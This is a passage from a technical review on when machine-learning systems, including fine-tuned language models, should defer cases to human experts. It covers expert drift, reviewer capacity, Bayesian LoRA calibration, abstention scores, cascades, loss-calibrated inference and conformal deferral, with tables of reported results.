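On MiceBone, both methods did better with most of the experts' answers missing than with all present. The eight experts had similar accuracies, which differed somewhat between the training and test images. With complete data, the baseline favoured the expert with the best training record, who then did worse on the test images. This is the same mistake as concluding from three correct answers out of three that an expert is always right. Dividing the work evenly among the experts improved accuracy on this dataset.

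### Experts whose accuracy changes

A long record can also give a misleading estimate if the expert's accuracy has changed. Suppose a doctor was right on 180 of the last 200 cases but on only 6 of the last 10. With a uniform prior, the posterior mean is 0.90 using the whole record and 0.58 using the last ten cases. If the model is 80% sure, the system defers under the first estimate and keeps the case under the second. Treating all 200 cases as equally relevant gives a narrow posterior around the doctor's average accuracy over the whole period, which may differ from the doctor's current accuracy.

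An expert's accuracy can change substantially over time. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study in which 197 radiologists reading mammograms correctly classified 83% of healthy patients in the early morning and 72% in the late morning. The paper's system gives the deferral output a memory by using a recurrent network, which carries information from one case to the next. The network receives each case along with whether the expert was right on the last deferred case with a known outcome.

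They tested it on CIFAR-10 with simulated experts whose accuracy followed that of three real annotators over a session. Compared with an L2D system that ignored time, it raised the team's accuracy by 3.3, 2.2 and 0.9 points. Replaying the annotators' actual answers gave gains of 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, though with 200 answers, the 0.8-point gain could have been due to chance. On chest X-rays, the average AUC rose from 0.792 to 0.836, but the researchers had exaggerated the radiologists' fatigue to make the methods easier to tell apart. In both tests, the system deferred less as the expert tired.

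Most of the gain came from learning the usual pattern of fatigue. Withholding all feedback about the expert's answers reduced performance by at most 0.4 points. Feedback helped more when the expert departed from the pattern, such as during a sudden slump.

A system that has stopped deferring gets no new answers from the expert, so it cannot detect when the expert has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring an occasional case to check. In *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, Montreuil, Dang and colleagues study learning under this kind of limited feedback when the available experts change over time. They prove that their method's total regret over T cases grows no faster than T^(2/3), so the average regret per case shrinks towards zero.

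### More deferrals than reviewers can handle

A deferral rule that compares accuracies doesn't account for how many cases people can review. In the earlier example with a true logit variance of 4 and a doctor who is right 80% of the time, the system should defer 56 of every 100 patients. If it approximates the variance as 9, it defers 74. If the clinic sees 100 patients a day and has enough staff to review only 56, the backlog grows by 18 patients a day.

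The clinic could let the model decide the excess cases, but the result depends on how the clinic chooses them. If it ranks the day's patients by the model's confidence and sends the 56 with the lowest confidence to the doctor, it defers exactly the right patients, because the error in this example doesn't change their order. If it defers patients as they arrive until the doctor has no time left, about 14 who should have seen the doctor do not, and about 14 others do instead. This adds about 2.3 mistakes per 100 patients, compared with 0.6 if the doctor had time for all 74.

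When even the correct number of deferrals exceeds the expert's capacity, the system should handle the cases where the expert would help least. With room for only 40 patients, the threshold in this example drops from 0.80 to 0.73, which has the same effect as a penalty of 0.07 per deferral. Nguyen and colleagues object that ranking cases after training requires scoring all of them before deciding any. Their method instead sets upper and lower limits during training on each decision-maker's share of the work. A clinic can also base its threshold on recent patients, but a sudden run of unusual cases would then exceed its capacity.

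Reviewers may also try to keep up by working faster. Nguyen and colleagues mention a radiologist who made a wrong diagnosis on a day with 162 cases, compared with an average of 50. If overwork reduced the doctor's accuracy in the example from 80% to 70%, the system should defer only 34 patients per 100. A system that still used the 80% figure would defer 56, or 74 with the wider posterior.

Accurate experts are especially at risk, because an unconstrained system sends them the most work. In one test on the Chaoyang dataset with three experts, the system sent 46% of all images to the expert who was right 99% of the time, and the team's accuracy was 97.4%. Sharing the deferred images equally lowered the team's accuracy to 96.4%. The one-point advantage depends on the best expert staying 99% accurate while handling nearly twice as many images as under equal sharing.

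## Fine-tuned language models that pass on hard questions

A language model can pass hard questions to a person or to a stronger model. Because these models have billions of weights, Bayesian methods usually cover only a small set of added weights and treat the rest as exactly known. Most tests of these methods use multiple-choice questions and measure calibration, which does not show whether a system would defer the right questions.

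### A posterior over the adapters only

Fine-tuning adapts a pretrained model to a task by training it further. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the pretrained weight matrix W₀ stays fixed, and the layer computes W₀x + BAx, where B and A are narrow matrices called adapters. If W₀ has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds 16.8 million weights, while adapters of rank 8 together hold 65,536. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2023) reports about 6 million adapter weights for Llama2-7B, a model with 7 billion weights.

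They argue that Bayesian inference is most useful for fine-tuning, because pretrained models are already fairly well calibrated and training on a small dataset makes them overconfident. But a posterior over the adapters ignores uncertainty about the pretrained weights. Suppose a model learned a wrong drug dose in pretraining, and the fine-tuning questions never mention that drug. All the sampled adapters may then give the same wrong answer, so the system answers the question instead of deferring to a human, even if the adapter posterior is exact.

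### Laplace on the adapters

Yang and colleagues applied the Laplace approximation to Llama2-7B in four steps:

1. They fine-tuned the adapters in the ordinary way, raising the probability of the letter or word that stands for the right answer.
2. They estimated the curvature with the Kronecker-factored version, treating A and B as separate layers. One of the two factors for each layer can be as large as W₀ itself, so they stored a compressed form of it.
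3. They chose the prior variance that gave the training data the highest estimated probability, which requires no held-out questions.
4. They linearised the model to get a Gaussian over the answer logits, drew samples from it and averaged the resulting probabilities.

The procedure added 1–5% to the memory needed for fine-tuning and about 10% to the time. All six question sets were multiple-choice or true/false. The table shows results for four of them before and after applying Laplace. In Winogrande, the model chooses which of two options fills a blank in a sentence, and the other two sets contain school science questions.

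| Question set | Accuracy: before | After | Calibration error: before | After | Log loss: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande, small | 67.4% | 67.3% | 0.312 | 0.021 | 3.15 | 0.60 |
| Winogrande, medium | 73.4% | 73.4% | 0.230 | 0.074 | 1.51 | 0.63 |
| ARC-Easy | 84.7% | 85.1% | 0.134 | 0.054 | 1.26 | 0.49 |
| OpenBookQA | 78.7% | 78.9% | 0.161 | 0.064 | 0.99 | 0.65 |

Accuracy hardly changed, while calibration error and log loss fell sharply. At a fixed threshold, the model would defer much more often. If all of the original model's calibration error on the small Winogrande set was overconfidence, its average confidence was about 98.6%, so at most 7% of the questions could have had a confidence below 0.8. After Laplace, the average confidence was at most 69.4%, so at least 35% of the questions must have had a confidence below 0.8.

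The expert is right 80% of the time and the model 67%, so deferring more questions would help even if the system chose them at random. Sending a random extra 28% of questions to the expert would prevent about 3.6 mistakes per 100 questions. A gain of that size at a fixed threshold would therefore not show that Laplace had identified the hard questions.

The measures in the table cannot show how well Laplace ranks questions for deferral either. On the medium Winogrande set, a model that assigned 73.4% confidence to every answer would have a calibration error of zero and a log loss of 0.58, both better than Laplace's, but it would be useless for choosing which questions to defer. Laplace may still rank the questions well, but testing this would require measuring accuracy at different deferral rates.

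Temperature scaling achieved much of the improvement that Laplace did. When Yang and colleagues set aside a fifth of the training data to tune both methods, scaling reduced the calibration error on the small Winogrande set from 0.308 to 0.128, and Laplace reduced it to 0.078. Laplace had the lower calibration error on five of the six sets. On the two-choice sets, however, scaling cannot change which questions the system defers if the share it defers is fixed.

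Laplace helped less on unfamiliar subjects. After fine-tuning on OpenBookQA, the model was right on about 37% of law questions with or without Laplace. Laplace reduced the calibration error from 0.352 to 0.247, but the log loss was still 1.74, which is worse than the 1.39 from giving each of the four options a probability of 25%.

### Other posteriors on the same questions

Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, compared Laplace with dropout, ensembles of ten adapters and three newer methods:

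- BLoB, introduced in *BLoB* (2024), is mean-field variational inference on A. It learns a mean and a width for every weight in A but a single value for every weight in B.
- ScalaBL, from *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025), places random multipliers between A and B. At rank 8 it learns eight widths per matrix, where BLoB would learn 32,768 for a matrix with 4,096 columns.
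- TFB adds noise to finished adapters. It searches for the largest noise level that keeps the log loss on the training questions within a set tolerance, here 0.3%.

The width under TFB therefore depends on a tolerance that the user chooses, just as the width under dropout depends on the dropout rate. The table gives results for Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, averaged over four training runs.

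| Method | Winogrande, small: accuracy | Calibration error | Log loss | ARC-Easy: accuracy | Calibration error | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 71.1% | 0.268 | 2.79 | 95.4% | 0.039 | 0.32 |
| Temperature scaling | 71.1% | 0.138 | 0.65 | 95.4% | 0.018 | 0.14 |
| Dropout, rate 0.1 | 70.9% | 0.270 | 2.77 | 95.3% | 0.040 | 0.32 |
| Ensemble of 10 | 72.1% | 0.210 | 1.81 | 95.6% | 0.032 | 0.26 |
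| Laplace | 71.2% | 0.136 | 0.62 | 94.7% | 0.317 | 0.49 |
| BLoB | 72.7% | 0.099 | 0.59 | 96.0% | 0.009 | 0.11 |
| ScalaBL | 71.6% | 0.110 | 0.62 | 95.5% | 0.021 | 0.14 |
| TFB | 71.2% | 0.220 | 1.63 | 95.6% | 0.025 | 0.19 |

Dropout had almost no effect, and the ensemble helped only moderately, perhaps because all its members share the same pretrained weights. BLoB did best, but temperature scaling, which uses no posterior, came close. The advantage of the Bayesian methods also shrank with more training data. As the Winogrande training set grew from 160 questions to 10,234, the calibration error fell from 0.294 to 0.076 with ordinary fine-tuning and from 0.134 to 0.046 with BLoB.

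On ARC-Easy, Laplace made the model underconfident, whereas ordinary fine-tuning makes it overconfident. The problem was worse in the 14-billion-weight version, which answered 97.2% of the questions correctly with Laplace but had a calibration error of 0.408. A model that accurate can hardly be overconfident, so its average confidence must have been about 56%. With a threshold of 0.8, it would then pass at least two-fifths of the questions to an expert. An expert who is right 80% of the time would make about 8 mistakes on 40 such questions, while the model makes fewer than 3 on all 100.

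Results also depend on the implementation. *BLoB* reports a calibration error of 0.333 and an accuracy of 80% for Laplace with Llama2-7B on ARC-Easy, where Yang and colleagues had found 0.054 and 85%. A team that adopts Laplace for adapters should therefore compare average confidence with accuracy before setting a threshold.

A model can also have a low calibration error without having learned anything. With the smallest Qwen3 model, BLoB had the lowest calibration error of all the methods on the small Winogrande set (0.016), but it was right on only 50.1% of these two-choice questions. Its log loss of 0.694 is about what a model gets by giving both options 50%. With an 80% threshold, the system would defer nearly every question, which is at least safe. The model with ordinary fine-tuning was right on 57.4% of the questions, but its average confidence was about 97%, so the system would let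 it answer almost all of them.

Researchers have mostly judged later variational methods by the same measures. *C-LoRA* (2025) makes the widths depend on the question. In *Bayesian-LoRA*, Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026) report calibration errors up to 84% lower than with ordinary LoRA on models with 7 to 30 billion weights, using about 1.2 times the training resources.

Samplawski and colleagues also ran an active-learning test, which is closer to deferral because the model's uncertainty determines which questions a person labels. They tested a model that accepts images on multiple-choice questions about graphs. ScalaBL did especially well, and BLoB did about as well as dropout, although dropout had been far worse calibrated in the earlier tests. Calibration therefore predicted poorly how useful the chosen questions would be, though the methods also differ in how well they learn from few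 examples.

### Sampling the adapters

*C-LoRA* describes Markov chain sampling over millions of adapter weights as too computationally demanding. But by October 2026, Sahin, Kaya and colleagues had done it with a Langevin sampler, which adds random noise to training steps, in *Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026). They found that gradients computed from small batches of text are occasionally very far from the true gradient, which can disrupt the sampler. Their method takes a kind of median of three gradient estimates and corrects it with a fourth, limiting the size of the correction. It also takes shorter steps where the gradient is steep. The method matched or beat the leading alternatives on measures of accuracy and uncertainty.

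Their proof of convergence uses relative Fisher information, which can be small even when the sampler gives the wrong weights to well-separated peaks of the posterior. Wrong weights can change the decision to defer. In the melanoma example with three networks, the weight given to the third network determines whether the patient sees a doctor.

### Accuracy at different abstention rates

*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) points out that common measures value an abstention differently. Suppose one system answers all 100 questions and gets 70 right, while another answers only 40 of them and gets 36 right. The second system has higher accuracy on the questions it answers (90% against 70%), but fewer correct answers overall (36 against 70). For a fair comparison, the paper recommends comparing error rates at the same coverage, which is the share of questions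 answered.

Few tests of Bayesian fine-tuning let the model pass on hard questions. The clearest is Chen's multiple-choice test on sound recordings, described earlier, in which variational training raised coverage by about 17 points. Most of that gain came without using the posterior's spread at prediction time. *A Bayesian Hybrid Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Method for Large Language Models* (2025) fitted variational adapters to the small language model RoBERTa-base. Rejecting the 10% of news items with the highest variance raised accuracy by about 3%, but the task was sorting news into four categories, which is much easier than answering open questions.

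Scores that take little compute can produce gains of similar size or larger. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compared the average log probability of the words in an answer with self-verification, in which the same model judges whether its answer is correct. On ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions, self-verification reduced Qwen-7B's error rate at 80% coverage from 36.9% to 27.1%. At a 10% error rate, it raised coverage from 1% to 46%. On multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, self-verification reduced the error rate at 80% coverage only from 44.4% to 39.5%. Adding up the log probabilities instead of averaging them reduced it further, to 37.5%. The best low-compute score therefore depends on the questions, so a team would have to compare scores on its own data.

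These scores and the adapter posteriors share a weakness. If the model learned a falsehood in pretraining, its answer may have a high probability, pass the model's own check and stay the same under every sampled adapter.

### Free text

Written answers are harder to score because a model can express the same answer in many ways. If it gives three wordings of the right answer a probability of 0.3 each, the answer has a total probability of 0.9, but no single wording has a probability above 0.3. Rabanser and Papernot note that researchers have not agreed on how to turn the probabilities of word sequences into abstention scores, and that small changes to the prompt can have a much larger effect than the choice of method.

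One solution is to generate several answers and measure how much they agree. In *LUQ* (2024), models that used such a score to decline about 15% of questions requiring long answers typically improved their factuality scores by more than 5%. The samples all come from one setting of the weights, so their disagreement does not measure posterior spread. Generating several complete answers to each question also takes more computation than reading off a probability.

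### Passing questions to a stronger model or a person

In a cascade, a cheaper model answers the questions on which its confidence is high and sends the rest to a stronger model. *From Deferral to Learning* (2025) cites a cascade that reduced the use of its strongest model by up to 82.5% while keeping the error rate below a chosen limit with high probability. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), a model can hand over partway through an answer, based on a running estimate of its chance of success. The gains depend on how well calibrated this estimate is.

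Escalating more items can reduce accuracy. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested cascades of models that check text for false statements. For three types of error, balanced accuracy peaked when the first model escalated 20–30% of items and fell with further escalation. For another type, any escalation reduced it. The first model in each cascade was the strongest overall, so later models could help only on items where they had different strengths. This is consistent with the L2D rule that low confidence justifies deferral only if the next decision-maker is likely to do better.

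*Cascaded Language Models for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (2025) adds a person as the last stage of its cascade and uses the standard deviation of a posterior predictive distribution as the uncertainty score. The cascade beat single models on two sets of school science questions and one set of medical questions, but not on MedQA, another medical set.

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies deferral to human experts who have limited time. Its system groups questions by how many sampled answers agree and learns how accurate the model is in each group. It was tested on two sets of mathematics problems and on multiple-choice medical questions. The system learns whether an answer was right only if it defers the question and an expert reviews it. If the first two reviews in a group find correct answers, a simple estimate puts the model's accuracy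 at 100%. The system then stops deferring that group, so it gets no more reviews that could correct the estimate, even if the true accuracy is, say, 60%.

To prevent this, the method uses a cautious lower bound on accuracy and defers when the bound is below a threshold, which falls as the experts' queue grows. With 50,000 rounds and a threshold of 0.8, the system needs 60 correct answers in a row on a group before it stops deferring on that group. It therefore defers more at first, but the total extra loss grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, as long as no group's accuracy is too close to the threshold. The analysis assumes that the experts are always right, so it does not cover the tired or overloaded reviewers of the previous section.

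## Correcting the inference or the decision rule

The exact posterior is sufficient for every decision, whatever the losses, so a team that had it could reuse it for any deferral rule. An approximation lacks this property because it can be close to the posterior on average but inaccurate in the small region that determines whether a case should go to a person.

### Fitting the posterior for the decision

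*Approximate inference for the loss-calibrated Bayesian* (Lacoste-Julien, Huszár and Ghahramani, 2011) illustrates this with a nuclear power plant whose temperature is uncertain. Shutting the plant down incurs a moderate loss, but leaving it running above a critical temperature causes a meltdown. The posterior has a large peak at a safe temperature and a small one near the critical temperature.

In the invented figures below, 90% of the posterior is a bell curve centred on 300 degrees and the other 10% is a bell curve centred on 400, each with a standard deviation of 10. The critical temperature is 380. A meltdown costs 20 times as much as a shutdown, so the operator should shut the plant down if the chance of exceeding 380 is above 5%.

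| Distribution | Mean | Standard deviation | Chance of exceeding 380 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 310 | 32 | 9.8% | Shut down |
| Gaussian, reverse KL | 300 | 10 | 0.0% | Keep running |
| Gaussian, forward KL | 310 | 32 | 1.3% | Keep running |
| Wider Gaussian | 310 | 50 | 8.1% | Shut down |

The third distribution has the correct mean and standard deviation but leads to the wrong decision. The fourth is over-dispersed but leads to the right one.

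Lacoste-Julien and colleagues therefore judge an approximation q by its regret, the extra loss that its decisions cause under the exact posterior. Computing this regret requires the exact posterior, so they maximise a bound instead. They turn the loss L into a utility U = M − L, where M is a constant larger than any loss. For decisions h and weights w,

ln ∫ p(w | D) U(w, h) dw ≥ −KL(q ‖ p) + E_q[ln U(w, h)].

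The first term on the right is the ordinary variational inference objective. The second is larger when q puts more probability on weight settings under which the decisions do well. The algorithm alternates between fitting q for the current decisions and choosing the best decisions under the current q.

Adding the constant M to every utility does not change which decision is best, but it does change the fitted q. Kuśmierczyk, Sakaya and Klami (2019), in *Variational Bayesian Decision-making for Continuous Utilities*, show that the adjustment is strongest when the lowest possible utility is zero and disappears as M grows.

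### A better approximation usually helps more

Lacoste-Julien and colleagues tested their method on 100 simulated Gaussian process classification problems with 15 training cases each, using HMC to estimate the exact posterior's losses. The table gives the regret on test cases from the same range as the training cases, scaled so that 0 is the best possible result and 1 means making the wrong decision every time.

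| Model answers "yes" above | Laplace | Loss-calibrated Laplace | Expectation propagation (EP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.0009 | 0.0009 | 0.0005 |
| 0.16 | 0.0099 | 0.0084 | 0.0011 |
| 0.05 | 0.1891 | 0.1890 | 0.0033 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the width of the posterior hardly matters. Deferral thresholds lie away from 0.5, so the lower rows are more relevant. Laplace does much worse in those rows. Calibrating it for the loss barely helps, probably because the calibrated version still fits its Gaussian with a Laplace approximation. EP doesn't use the losses but does far better.

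Morais and Pillow (2022), in *Loss-calibrated expectation propagation for approximate Bayesian decision-making*, built the losses into expectation propagation (EP). EP represents each training case by a Gaussian factor and refits the factors one at a time. Their version adds a factor for the expected utility. In a version of the power-plant problem, their method shut the plant down, while variational inference, loss-calibrated variational inference and ordinary EP left it running.

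This advantage did not carry over to simulated classification problems, where calibrating for the loss made no significant difference to either EP or variational inference. Switching from variational inference to EP, however, reduced regret by a factor of 60 to 1,000 on test cases from the training range.

Cobb, Roberts and Gal (2018), in *Loss-Calibrated Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, extended the idea to dropout networks. They add the following term to the training loss for each case:

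−ln Σ u(h, y) p(y | x, w), summed over the possible labels y.

Here h is the network's current decision for the case, and u is the utility of that decision if the true label is y. They tested this by labelling every pixel of street scenes, with higher utilities for finding cars, cyclists and pedestrians.

| Training | Utility when choosing the most likely label | Utility when choosing the label with the highest expected utility |
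|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dropout | 0.619 | 0.676 |
| Extra weight on important classes | 0.633 | 0.682 |
| Loss-calibrated dropout | 0.652 | 0.685 |

Using the utilities at prediction time produced most of the gain, raising the ordinary network's score by 0.057. Loss-calibrated training then added 0.009. Its advantage was clearer in a test on handwritten digits where half the training labels were random. Giving important digits extra weight made the network overfit the wrong labels, while loss-calibrated training gave the highest utility.

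### Leaving the posterior alone

Loss-calibrated inference requires a new fit whenever the losses change, so a hospital that revised the loss it assigns to a referral every year would have to retrain its model every year. Kuśmierczyk and colleagues also found the method about ten times slower than ordinary variational inference, and it reduced the loss by only 1–4% on a music-listening dataset.

A second paper by Kuśmierczyk, Sakaya and Klami (2019), *Correcting Predictions for Approximate Bayesian Inference*, keeps the posterior and replaces the decision rule. A small neural network, trained on cases with known outcomes to reduce the loss, takes 20 quantiles of the predictive distribution and outputs a decision. With weighted absolute error as the loss, this reduced the loss by 7–24% on the same music data. A simpler version, which could only choose a different quantile, gave no improvement.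 That failure resembles the deferral examples in which a new threshold could not repair errors that varied from case to case.

In one regression problem, variational inference converged to a bad solution in three of ten runs, and the learned rule recovered nearly optimal decisions in all three. On the music data with squared-error loss, however, the rule overfitted and brought no improvement.

A flexible decision rule can also override the model. Kuśmierczyk and colleagues fitted a straight line to curved data and used a network as the decision rule. The network learned to fit the curve, even though its only input was the line's predictions. This lowers the loss on familiar data, but the decisions no longer follow from the model. To prevent this, they penalise decisions that differ from those of the standard rule.

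Their experiments all involve numerical predictions, but the idea also applies to deferral. The second network of Liu and colleagues, described earlier, is a learned rule of this kind.

### A loss table with a "defer" action

Vadera, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Post-hoc loss-calibration for Bayesian neural networks*, correct the predicted probabilities using cases without labels. They test the method on the losses behind Chow's rule, with r as the fixed loss from deferring:

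| Action | Loss if the model's answer is right | Loss if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Give the answer | 0 | 1 |
| Defer | r | r |

A correcting network produces new probabilities q(y | x) from each case's features. Training minimises

E_q[ℓ(h, y)]/M + KL(q ‖ p),

where p is the approximate posterior predictive, ℓ is the loss from the table, M is again at least the largest loss, and h is the best action under the current q. Training alternates between updating q and h.

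With M = 1, the best q for a single case depends on h. If h is "defer", the loss is r for every label, so the best q equals p. If h is an answer, we get the best q from p by dividing the probability of every label other than h by e (about 2.72) and rescaling the result to sum to one. The table applies these formulas with r = 0.2, so the system defers when the top probability is below 0.8.

| Original top probability | Corrected probability if h is the answer | Corrected probability if h is "defer" |
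|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.55 |

At an original probability of 0.70, the result depends on where training starts. If h is the answer, the corrected probability is above 0.8 and the system keeps the case. If h is "defer", the probability stays at 0.70 and the system defers. The same dependence holds for any original probability between about 0.60 and 0.80. If training starts from the original probabilities, as in one version of the method, the ideal correction changes no decisions.

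The objective contains no labels, so it provides no information about whether the model is overconfident. Cobb and colleagues' extra term has a similar weakness with this loss table, because it is constant for deferred cases and otherwise rewards a higher probability for the answer the network has already chosen.

Vadera and colleagues nevertheless report that the correction helped on CIFAR-10 photographs they had rotated by up to 30 degrees. At every referral cost, the corrected system had a lower average loss than the sampler it started from and was more accurate on the photographs it kept. It also beat a loss-calibrated version of that sampler. The formula for a single case does not explain these gains, which more likely arise because the correcting network shares its weights across all photographs and trained on ten rotated copies of each.

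On a small synthetic problem without deferral, the correction reduced the average loss from 0.019 to 0.016 for variational inference and from 0.021 to 0.018 for a Laplace approximation. Both reductions were smaller than the variation between repeats.

### Thresholds with a guarantee

Labelled held-out cases can reveal overconfidence directly. Geifman and El-Yaniv use them in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) to set a confidence threshold with a guaranteed error rate. The user supplies a trained classifier, a confidence score, a target error rate and an acceptable chance δ that the guarantee fails. A binary search then looks for a threshold at which an upper bound on the error rate meets the target.

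Suppose a threshold keeps 500 held-out cases, and the model is wrong on 10 of them. The observed error rate is 2%, but the true rate could be higher. With δ = 5%, the upper bound on the true rate is 3.4% if this is the only threshold tested. If the search tests ten thresholds and divides δ equally among them, the bound rises to about 4.2%.

The guarantee holds for any confidence score, including one from a very poor posterior. If the score ranks the cases badly, the system has to defer more of them to reach the same error rate, and it may find no acceptable threshold.

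Conformal prediction gives a different guarantee. It produces a set of plausible labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability 1 − α. In *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025), Bary, Macq and Petit let the model answer when the set has one label and defer when it has several. One way to build the sets, with α = 5% and 1,000 labelled cases, is as follows:

1. For each labelled case, calculate one minus the probability that the model gives to the true label.
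2. Sort these scores and take the 951st smallest as the cut-off.
3. For a new case, include every label for which one minus its probability is no higher than the cut-off.

If the cut-off is 0.85, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 0.15. With two labels, the system therefore answers when its top probability is above 0.85. This rule is an ordinary confidence threshold chosen from labelled data.

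When the system defers, it chooses the expert with the best record of distinguishing between the labels in the set. A dermatologist who is good at telling melanomas from moles would get a case with those two labels, even if the dermatologist is poor at recognising other conditions.

Bary and colleagues compared this method with Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick's L2D method for several experts. The table gives results for ResNet-18, with the L2D network starting from a trained classifier. HAM10000 contains photographs of skin lesions.

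| System | CIFAR-10H: accuracy | Deferral rate | HAM10000: accuracy | Deferral rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 91.7% | 0% | 81.2% | 0% |
| Best expert alone | 99.0% | 100% | 80.6% | 100% |
| L2D | 99.6% | 100% | 89.2% | 15% |
| Conformal deferral | 99.2% | 49% | 89.6% | 39% |

On CIFAR-10H, conformal deferral was almost as accurate as the L2D model with half the deferrals. On HAM10000, the two were about equally accurate, but conformal deferral deferred more than twice as often. Bary and colleagues attribute this to the L2D model's extra training, which improved its own predictions. The skin experts were simulated, so their accuracy on hard lesions may not resemble that of dermatologists.

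The main advantage of conformal deferral is that it needs few expert answers. It used 1,500 answers per expert on CIFAR-10H and 840 on HAM10000, compared with 50,000 and 8,000 for L2D. Bary and colleagues estimate that L2D would need at least 11,000 answers per expert on CIFAR-10H to beat conformal deferral reliably.

### What the guarantees leave out

The conformal guarantee limits how often the sets miss the true label across all cases, but not how often the model is wrong on the cases it answers alone. Suppose the sets miss the true label in five of 100 cases, and 40 cases go to an expert because their sets contain several labels. All five misses could be among the other 60 cases, which would give the model an error rate of 8.3% on those cases. The guarantee also doesn't cover the expert's mistakes. Bary and colleagues chose α to maximise accuracy on 700 labelled cases, so it was not a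 limit fixed in advance. Geifman and El-Yaniv's method does bound the error rate on the cases that the model keeps, which is usually what a clinic wants to know.

Both guarantees are averages, so a 5% error rate on kept cases could mean 2% for nine-tenths of the patients and 32% for the rest. A clinic can set a separate threshold for each known group, but this takes labelled cases from every group. To show with 95% confidence that an error rate is below 5%, the clinic needs at least 59 labelled cases kept by a single pre-chosen threshold, with no mistakes among them. For an error rate below 1%, it needs at least 299. This method cannot guarantee an error rate for each individual patient.

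Both methods also require the held-out and future cases to be exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution does not depend on their order. A new hospital or camera can break this assumption. In the retinopathy benchmark, at a 50% deferral rate, the single network was wrong on 4.1% of the remaining American photographs but 12.4% of the remaining Indian ones. A 5% limit established in the United States would not have held for the Indian patients.

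### Checking the approximation itself

A team with no labels from the new hospital can still use three common checks to see whether its approximation matches the exact posterior for the same model. If it doesn't, the system may show less uncertainty about unfamiliar patients than it would with the exact posterior.

The importance-weight check draws weight settings w from the approximation q and calculates the ratio

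p(D | w) p(w) / q(w)

for each. The ratios are all equal if q is the exact posterior. If q is too narrow, a few draws from its edges have enormous ratios. The usual diagnostic estimates a number k that measures how extreme the largest ratios are, and a common rule is to distrust the approximation if k is above 0.7.

For the two correlated weights in the section on mean-field inference, the approximation has a tenth of the correct variance in the direction where both weights rise together. One minus this fraction gives a k of 0.9. The team would therefore learn from the check that the system may keep cases it should defer, but not which ones.

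The check would not detect a missed peak. In the power-plant example, draws from the narrow Gaussian around 300 degrees all have nearly the same ratio because none comes near 400. The check also gives false alarms in large networks. If the variances of a million independent weights are each wrong by 1%, hardly any deferral decisions change, but the ratios vary so much that the effective number of draws falls by a factor of more than 10²¹.

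Simulation-based calibration tests the method on data with a known answer:

1. Draw weights from the prior and use them to simulate a training set.
2. Fit the approximation to the simulated data.
3. Find the rank of the true logit for a test case among the logits sampled from the approximation.
4. Repeat this a few hundred times.

With exact inference, the true logit is equally likely to have any rank. It falls too often at both ends of the ranking if the approximation is too narrow, and too often in the middle if the approximation is too wide. If the approximation's mean is consistently too low or too high, the ranks cluster at one end.

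In the example with two correlated weights, the mean-field 90% interval would contain the true logit only 40% of the time for the input (1, 1), but 98% of the time for (1, −1). This would show the team that the system defers too few cases of the first kind and too many of the second. The team has to check the two kinds separately, because pooling them gives 69% coverage and hides the second error. It can also apply its deferral rule to the simulated cases and count the wrong decisions, which measures errors in both the deferral rate and the order in which cases are deferred.

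The main drawback is having to refit the model hundreds of times, which is practical only for small models or a single layer. Because the simulated data come from the model itself, the check also cannot detect when the model is wrong for real patients.

The third check is to run HMC on a smaller version of the problem and compare the decisions. In regression tests, Kuśmierczyk and colleagues used HMC to show that variational inference needed about 10,000 training steps to reach the best possible loss, and that its decisions were still clearly worse after 1,000. For deferral, the team should compare the two methods' probabilities case by case and count how many fall on opposite sides of the threshold. This directly reveals a wrong deferral rate and wrongly ordered cases, including those caused by a peak the approximation missed, if HMC finds it.

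The small model may behave differently from the one in use. Farquhar and colleagues found that assuming independent weights did less damage in deeper networks, and Kirsch found that ensemble members disagreed less as networks got wider. Before relying on the result for a larger network, a team could run the comparison at two or three sizes to see whether the errors increase or decrease with size.
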